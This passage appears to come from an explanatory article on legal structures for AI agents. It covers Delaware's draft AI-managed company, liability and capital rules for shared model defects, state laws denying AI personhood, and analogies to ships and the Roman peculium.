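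Zucca also raises the problem that many companies may use the same model, and adding up liability does not solve it. Suppose the 100 agents share a defect with a 1 per cent chance of making them all do damage in the same year. The expected damage is still 1 million dollars a year, but it now comes from a rare disaster costing 100 million. Even a single company could pay only its 1 million, so the expected payment is 10,000 dollars a year however the owner divides the business.

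The developer is in the best position to prevent such a defect, but Zucca thinks developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. Regulators often make the bank keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model could not pay. The developer would have to bear the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work.

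Ordinary capital rules might not help either. European insurers have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. If a shared failure has a one-in-250 chance of happening, an insurer could satisfy such a rule without setting anything aside for it, and the rule would not reward the insurer for making the failure less likely. Zucca would therefore judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

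If developers had to pay for every loss from a defect, they might release fewer models or stop letting people download them. Courts would also have to distinguish defects from misuse, which is difficult when the same ability can serve a security tester or a thief. But someone has to bear the loss, and under a limited shield it is often the victims, who had no say in which model the company used.

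### Congress and the states

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents about the AIC, including any safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

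On 19 November, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. Legislators are not expected to consider it until 2027. Because it would impose a tax, three fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it. The state has a financial reason to persist, because it gets more than 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of its revenue, from company taxes and fees, according to Spotlight Delaware. The outlet also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new kind of company as a "huge benefit" to that income.

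Other states have moved in the opposite direction:

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI, animals, objects and features of the environment cannot be persons | Law since 2022 |
| Utah | Public bodies may not grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI | Law since 2024 |
| Ohio | AI could not own property or manage a company | Introduced in 2025 as House Bill 469; lapses if not passed by the end of 2026 |
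| Kentucky | AI could not be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

The Idaho and Utah laws would not necessarily affect an AIC. They deny personhood to an AI, but an AIC's rights would belong to the company, not to the AI that manages it. A Utah court could let the company sue without treating its manager as a person. Both laws also cover much more than software. Utah's list includes bodies of water and plants, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about rights for rivers as about AI agents.

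The Ohio bill directly conflicts with Delaware's plan. It would void the appointment of an AI as a company's manager, and any assets connected with an AI would belong to the humans or organisations responsible for it. In Kentucky, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, proposed the state's bill. A legislature could prevent people from using an AI to avoid responsibility without preventing the AI from owning things, or do the reverse. Delaware's draft would leave criminal law in force.

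### Ships, slaves and companies

An AIC is only one of the forms that lawyers could adapt for AI agents. Some are much older than the modern company.

| Form | Who owns the assets | What a victim can reach | What the AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, as now | The person or firm that uses it | That party's assets, if it is liable | Whatever its user lets it handle |
| Ship | The ship's owner | The ship itself | Nothing of its own |
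| Roman slave's fund | The master | The fund, and sometimes more | The fund, until the master takes it back |
| AIC or A-corp | A company that a human or another company owns | The company's assets | The company's business |
| Full personhood | The AI | The AI's assets | Its own property |

In maritime law, someone with a claim from a collision can often sue the ship itself. A court can seize the ship and sell it, even if the owner is abroad or unknown. In the *Malek Adhel* case of 1844, the United States Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent. A similar rule would let a victim claim against an AI agent without first working out who was behind it.

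The rule works for ships because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. If a court seized a copy of an AI agent, that copy might sell for little while another kept running elsewhere. Even a ship can lose its value when victims most need it. After the *Titanic* sank, its owner asked American courts to limit its liability to about $92,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats and the prepaid fares and freight.

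Registration would partly solve this problem by tying each agent to a name that victims could look up, as a number plate does for a car. It would not provide money to compensate them, or settle whether 18 identical copies are one agent or 18, a question Arbel and colleagues raise. That question matters little for the debts of an AIC or an A-corp. But Delaware's draft requires "the manager" to sign a record of every action, and does not specify whose signature counts when many copies act as the manager.

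Making the AI itself a legal person would go furthest. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that once AIs have self-awareness and agency, the law could make them persons, as it did with companies. An AI could then be a director, a partner or a member of a firm. Delaware's draft would let an AI manage a company but never be its member. Membership matters because the members of an LLC are entitled to its profits.

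The Roman slave's fund, or *peculium*, is closer to the Delaware proposal. A slave could own nothing in law, but a master could set aside money or goods for the slave to trade with. Outsiders who dealt with the slave could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, minus what the slave owed the master. If the fund held 10,000 coins and the slave owed the master 3,000, outsiders could recover up to 7,000. They could claim more if the master had authorised the deal or profited from it. An AIC would protect outsiders better, because its member could not withdraw money if that left the company with too little capital.

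The master could legally take back the whole fund at any time. Yet many masters let their slaves keep it, and some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom. The prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to work hard and trade honestly, so a master who seized the fund would lose more than he gained. A developer might let an AI agent keep its earnings for the same reason, but only if the agent worked better as a result.
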